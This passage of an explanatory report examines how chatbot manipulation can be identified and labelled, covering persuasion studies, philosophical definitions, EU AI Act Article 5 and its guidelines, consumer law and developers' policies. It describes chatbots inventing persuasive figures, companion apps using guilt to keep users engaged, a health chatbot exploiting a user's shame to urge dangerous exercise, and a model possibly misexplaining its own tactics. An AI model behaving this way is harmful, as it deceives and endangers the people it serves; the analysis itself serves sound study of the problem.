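This suggests that the chatbot's influence depended heavily on people not knowing what it was doing. But the interface revealed the tactics and the incentives together. Nadia would probably discount an adviser's recommendation once she learned of the hidden commission, even if nobody pointed out the flattery. Showing some people only the tactics and others only the incentives would help separate the two effects. Researchers could also attach the same warnings to an honest chatbot. If people then ignored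 good advice, the warnings would be making them distrustful in general rather than better at recognising manipulation.

### Persuading people with facts

The most persuasive chatbots may persuade people without any of the eight cues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examines how much information models give people in political conversations. The researchers randomly assigned the models' prompts, then calculated the average number of claims the model made under each prompt and participants' average attitude afterwards. This avoids the problem with the guilt correlations, because a stubborn participant cannot affect which prompt the model receives. The prompts could still differ in other ways, such as tone.

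According to the summary of the results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual information. Model size and tailoring messages to individuals mattered less. But the information was not always true. Hackenburg and colleagues also scored the claims for accuracy and found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

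Suppose a chatbot argues for public ownership of the railways with 20 specific figures. If all of them are correct and relevant, it may be using rational persuasion. If it made up four of them, it has given people false information. Both versions might change the same number of minds, so researchers could not tell from the size of the effect which one was honest.

### Does a label need an effect?

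Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulative action as an attempt, so an action can be manipulative even if it fails, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Iago would still have tried to manipulate Othello if Othello had laughed at his hints. Other accounts refer to results. Van Dijk requires harm to the recipients' interests, and Klenk's account of injustice concerns behaviour that the injustice helps to explain.

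Developers also have a practical reason to count failed attempts as manipulation. Suppose a guilt appeal annoys 95 people in 100 and makes them slightly less likely to agree, but makes the other five much more likely to agree. An experiment might find an average effect of zero or even a negative one. If a chatbot sent this message to a million people, it would still strongly affect 50,000 of them, and these might be the people who already feel guilty too easily.

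A label that was unrelated to any effect would need another justification, however. Saying that the cues cause process harm isn't enough, because the claim that guilt appeals undermine reasoning is also about an effect on people, and it could be false. If a guilt appeal left people's reasoning intact, the codebook's own definition would give no good reason to label it manipulative. A company might still want to discourage such appeals because they are rude or users dislike them, but "rude" or "unwelcome" would then be a more accurate label.

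Belief change is also a poor measure of damage to reasoning. A better experiment would vary both the cue and the quality of the argument. For example, researchers could give people a strong or a weak argument for plan B, with or without a guilt appeal, and count how many choose the plan.

| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt appeal | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Guilt appeal | 47% | 43% | 45% |

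In this invented result, the guilt appeal doesn't make plan B more popular overall. But the difference between the strong and weak arguments shrinks from 30 points to 4, so people who hear the appeal respond much less to how good the argument is. If manipulation is defined as undermining reason, that would support labelling the appeal as manipulative, even though a study that measured only belief change would find no effect.

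Other accounts need different tests. If manipulation is defined as pressure, researchers could ask people right after they agree, and again a week later, whether they think they made the right choice. If it is defined as hidden influence, researchers could reveal the chatbot's goal afterwards and let people choose again, although someone might reasonably change her mind only because she no longer trusts the source. A role-based label that records a breach of duty does not depend on any of these results. An adviser who hides a commission from Nadia breaks a duty to her even if she had already decided on plan B.

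## What do laws and developers' rules count as manipulation?

The European Union's AI Act bans an AI system for manipulating people only if the system distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A breach of duty like that of Nadia's adviser is not enough on its own. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

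The ban is in Article 5 of the Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which explain how it interprets each part of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

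### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) applies both to companies that put an AI system on the market and to organisations that use one. It has four main elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
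4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

A subliminal technique influences people without their noticing. The Commission's examples include briefly flashed images and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. This description of misdirection is close to Maillat and Oswald's account of manipulation, and both could also cover what a good teacher does.

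Techniques are purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, or if they "objectively aim" to do so. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. A technique can count even if the person is aware of it but unable to resist it, so an open guilt trip could qualify. No human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rated its answers preferred those that used them.

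That is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully". The Commission tries to reduce the conflict by excluding behaviour that is "merely incidental", but only if the provider took suitable precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. Whether a message counts as purposefully manipulative may therefore depend on what tests the provider ran before releasing the system.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam someone. A chatbot that invents a fact by accident may fall outside the definition, particularly if the provider has warned users about such errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections. The same false sentence could therefore count as a deceptive technique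 in one product but not in another.

To establish the second element, an authority can show either an objective or an effect. The objective may belong to the provider, the organisation using the system, or the system itself. For the effect to count, the technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says that such a decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice have thought about how it might affect their behaviour, even when the chatbot is honest.

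The third element requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an insurer's chatbot shows an honest message to 1,000 customers and a false deadline to another 1,000, chosen at random. Plan B is bought by 300 people who saw the honest message and 400 who saw the false deadline. The false deadline probably produced about 100 sales, but nobody can tell which of the 400 buyers would otherwise have declined. Under the Commission's approach, as in consumer law, an authority needs enough evidence that the effect is likely, not proof of what each buyer would have done. An experiment on groups could provide that evidence for the chatbot as a whole, but it could not determine the label for any single conversation.

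### How much harm is enough?

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission suggests looking at how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Small effects may add up over time, which matters most for psychological harm. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant.

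The Act's harm threshold makes some manipulation lawful. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some temporary stress, but the benefit to their health outweighs it, so the ban does not apply. In cases like this, the first element identifies the influence, and the evaluation of it then depends largely on the harm element. However, the Commission does not always separate identification from evaluation. It also says that subliminal techniques in a language course are "not manipulative" if the learner knows about them and freely agrees. Consent therefore removes the label from the language course, whereas the chatbot is still labelled manipulative but is allowed because the harm element is not met.

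The legal test is very different from a count of manipulative cues, as companion apps show. One of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. The ban does not cover an app that is merely more engaging because it seems human. De Freitas and colleagues' coders agreed that "You're leaving already?" was manipulative. One such reply would not break the law, but thousands of them, together with evidence that users could no longer stop using the app, might help to prove a violation.

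### Vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

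Its examples include an AI toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that aims predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. By contrast, a company that targets customers by the model of their phone does not exploit a specific economic situation, although the model may give some indication of their income.

Being over-indebted can count as such a situation. If the benefits office used an AI system to offer its repayment plans, some of its claimants might be protected. An authority would still have to show that the system exploited their debts and was likely to cause them significant harm. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may break Article 5(1)(a).

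### The test applied to a chatbot

The Commission's guidelines include the example of a chatbot meant to help users stay healthy. It exploits some users' vulnerabilities and steers them into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities, such as exercising too hard without rest or water. The Commission concludes that the system is prohibited, even though the provider did not intend this.

The last two elements are the easiest. One can reasonably expect some users to follow the advice when they otherwise would not have, and a heart attack is clearly significant harm. The provider's good intentions do not matter for the second element, because the effect is enough to meet it.

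The first element is harder to establish than the example suggests, because the Commission simply states that the chatbot exploits vulnerabilities. Suppose the chatbot writes, "It's better to drink after the workout than during it." This advice is dangerous for someone who trains hard in the heat, but it may be a mistake. Suppose instead that a user has said he is ashamed of being weak, and the chatbot writes, "Weak people stop for water. You don't have to be one of them." An authority would have a much stronger case with this second message because it uses what the user has revealed about himself, although both messages could lead to the same collapse.

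The Commission also relies on the provider's failure to take appropriate measures to prevent the harm. If the provider had tested for such replies and blocked nearly all of them, the Commission might decide differently, even for an identical conversation. The Commission also does not expect a provider to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in his life that the system has no information about.

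### Enforcement and amendments

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Because the fines are the highest in the Act, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

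The EU has since amended the Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, but the ban on manipulation already applies. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes two additions to Article 5, which will apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that create or "manipulate" intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Here "manipulate" means altering a picture, so labellers who search the amended Article will find the word used in two unrelated senses.

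### What critics said about the drafts

The wording changed a lot before the Act became law, and some of the best-known criticisms concern earlier versions. Tegan Cohen examined the Commission's 2021 draft, and Franklin and colleagues wrote about the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments. The table shows how far the final text and the guidelines address these criticisms.

| Criticism of the draft | Response in the final text or the guidelines |
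|---|---|
| Franklin: "personality traits" has no definition | The final Article 5(1)(b) does not use the phrase |
| Franklin: "subliminal" has no definition | The Commission adopts a broad one |
| Franklin: "informed decision" has no definition | The Commission defines it |
| Franklin: the ban covers behaviour but not preferences | Partly answered: the Commission also considers how people form opinions and beliefs |
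| Cohen: the ban on hidden influence covers only subliminal techniques | The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques |
| Cohen: only certain groups count as vulnerable | Partly answered: Article 5(1)(a) can cover other people's weaknesses |

Franklin and colleagues recommended a definition of subliminal techniques that covers any influence whose existence, workings or effects a person is likely to be unaware of. The Commission's definition is nearly the same. This wording deals with the term's vagueness, but it also covers much ordinary influence.

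They also proposed to identify purposeful manipulation by the incentives, intent and covertness that Carroll and colleagues describe. The Commission cites that work, but its definition requires neither human intent nor covertness. Their own definition of deception covers only misleading acts that are likely to cause significant harm, so a chatbot's harmless lie would not count as deception.

The point about preferences is more serious. Franklin and colleagues worry that a system could change what people want well before it changes what they do. Omar's taste for political quarrels, for example, might lead to harm only long after he watched the angry videos. The Commission says the delay does not matter as long as harm is reasonably likely. But an authority would still have to connect a video from last spring with a decision this autumn, and the longer the gap, the more other things could have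 caused the decision.

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Drawing on Belohrad, she distinguishes the content of a message from the intention behind it, and argues that the 2021 draft looked for hidden content when it should have looked for hidden intentions. For example, a tobacco company might pay influencers to show cigarettes in their videos. Teenagers can see the cigarettes but not the company's attempt to make them smoke, so a ban on subliminal techniques would probably miss this case. An app that uses peer pressure to help someone quit smoking exploits a weakness but doesn't hide its purpose, and Cohen regards it as persuasion.

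She objects to the rule on vulnerable groups because AI systems can find weaknesses in individuals. A healthy, well-paid adult of 40 belongs to none of the listed groups, but a system may learn that he spends recklessly late at night after an argument. The final Article 5(1)(b) adds social and economic situations to the list but would still exclude him. Article 5(1)(a) could now cover him, because the Commission says that messages exploiting a person's individual vulnerabilities can be a manipulative technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes the final provision as broader than the Commission's original proposal.

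A chatbot that covertly changed how 100,000 people voted might fit the first three elements of the ban more easily than the fourth, harm. Cohen points out that someone who manipulates a voter deprives him of the authorship of his vote. The voter may still suffer no injury, distress or financial loss. The Commission mentions wider harm to society, but mainly as something that may accompany these other kinds of harm.

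### The average consumer and deceptive interfaces

EU consumer law has long covered manipulation in commerce, without requiring significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is taken to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Commission explains that nobody has to prove that a practice changed an actual customer's behaviour. Accurate information can also be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

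This standard depends on how such a consumer would probably respond, so it does not require proof of intent. If the deadline in the plan B message is false, an authority can ask whether it would hurry a sensible customer, without finding out whether the sender meant to deceive or had copied an old date by mistake. The directive is stricter about false deadlines, because its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision.

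The average consumer is a legal construct, not the result of a survey. Authorities must judge how such a consumer would typically react, and they may disagree. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. This makes the construct more realistic but the consumer's reactions harder to predict.

Judging by the average person can also overlook the people most at risk, because a guilt appeal that overwhelms a few may leave the average person unmoved. For the AI Act, the Commission recommends considering the average individual in the affected group, but it allows authorities to look at particular people when manipulation is highly personalised. That protects the most susceptible people, though authorities then have to find out what happened to them.

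Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One example is the "roach motel" subscription, which is easy to start but hard to cancel. A tester can count the steps needed to join and to leave, which makes this one of the easier rules to check from outside. Article 25 does not cover many chatbots, because their providers do not run online platforms. Under the AI Act, the Commission treats such designs, known as dark patterns, as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques if they are likely to cause significant harm.

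### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI.

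The Code covers the risk that a model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The persuasion need not be false or hidden, so a model could pose this risk because it argues extremely well. A single message cannot show whether a model has that ability, so a developer has to test the model, for example by measuring how much conversations with it change people's minds, and then consider who might use it and on what scale.

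### Developers' own rules

Developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if a model reaches them. The table compares the 2025 versions of the *Model Spec*, the January 2026 constitution and the September 2025 revision of the framework.

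| Document | What it counts as manipulation | Closest account | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Model Spec* | Steering users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by leaving out facts or viewpoints | Hidden influence | Omissions, by comparing answers on both sides of an issue |
| Anthropic, constitution | Influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypasses a person's rational agency | Bypassing reason and exploited weaknesses | Some techniques, such as an irrelevant appeal to fear |
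| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | An ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | Harmful effects | Little from outputs alone |

The *Model Spec* covers a chatbot that is accurate but one-sided, unless the user asked it to take a side. A count of cues would miss this case. An outsider can see that the chatbot left something out, but cannot tell whether the model is pursuing an agenda or learned from text in which one side wrote more.

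Anthropic's constitution allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation. It also warns that something has probably gone wrong if the model is influencing people in ways it would not be comfortable telling them about. A developer can test this by asking the model to explain its approach, but a model that manipulates people might also give a misleading explanation.

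Both companies allow persuasion on request. The constitution applies its honesty rules only to what the model sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay or a role-play the user has set up does not break them. The *Model Spec* permits persuasive political writing for a general audience, but not writing that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

These exceptions are another reason for labellers to see the user's request. A chatbot might write "If you love your children, you'll vote for Morgan" because a user asked for a villain's line in a play or a campaign slogan. If the user had asked which candidate has the better housing policy, the chatbot would be using guilt to influence the user. The request shows whether the influence is the chatbot's or the user's, but a slogan written on request can still harm the voters who read it.

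The *Frontier Safety Framework* has no comparable rule on role-play or essays, because it concerns dangerous capabilities rather than how a model should answer a request. A model could reach the framework's threshold with calm, well-chosen arguments, but not with frequent guilt trips that persuaded nobody. The experiments on Gemini 3 Pro's efficacy are therefore more relevant to this threshold than the model's rate of manipulative cues.

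### Which legal elements can a labeller decide?

Suppose an authority gives annotators the full log of the well-being chatbot's conversations. The table shows how much of Article 5 they could settle.

| Element | What the log can show | What else an authority would need |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal technique | Very little, if the log contains only text | The images and sounds that users received |
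| Purposefully manipulative technique | Use of a weakness that the user has mentioned | How often it happens, and what precautions the provider took |
| Deceptive technique | What the chatbot claimed | Whether the claim is true, and whether users had been warned about errors |
| Objective | Usually nothing | Design documents, instructions and training goals |
| Effect on behaviour | What users say they did | A comparison with people who used a different version |
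| Decision not otherwise taken | Any plans that users mentioned beforehand | The same comparison |
| Significant harm | How dangerous the advice is | Medical or financial records, and the number of people affected |
| Vulnerable group, under Article 5(1)(b) | Any age, disability or debt that users mention | Data on whom the system targeted |

Annotators can judge the techniques most reliably. They could answer questions such as "Does the reply use a weakness that the user has disclosed?" and "Does it encourage something physically dangerous?" without deciding whether anyone broke the law. A reply that got "yes" to both, like the one about weak people and water, would be a good reason to ask the provider for its test results. But if annotators had only the log, they would have to guess what the provider had done beforehand and what the user would have done anyway before calling the reply a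 breach of Article 5.
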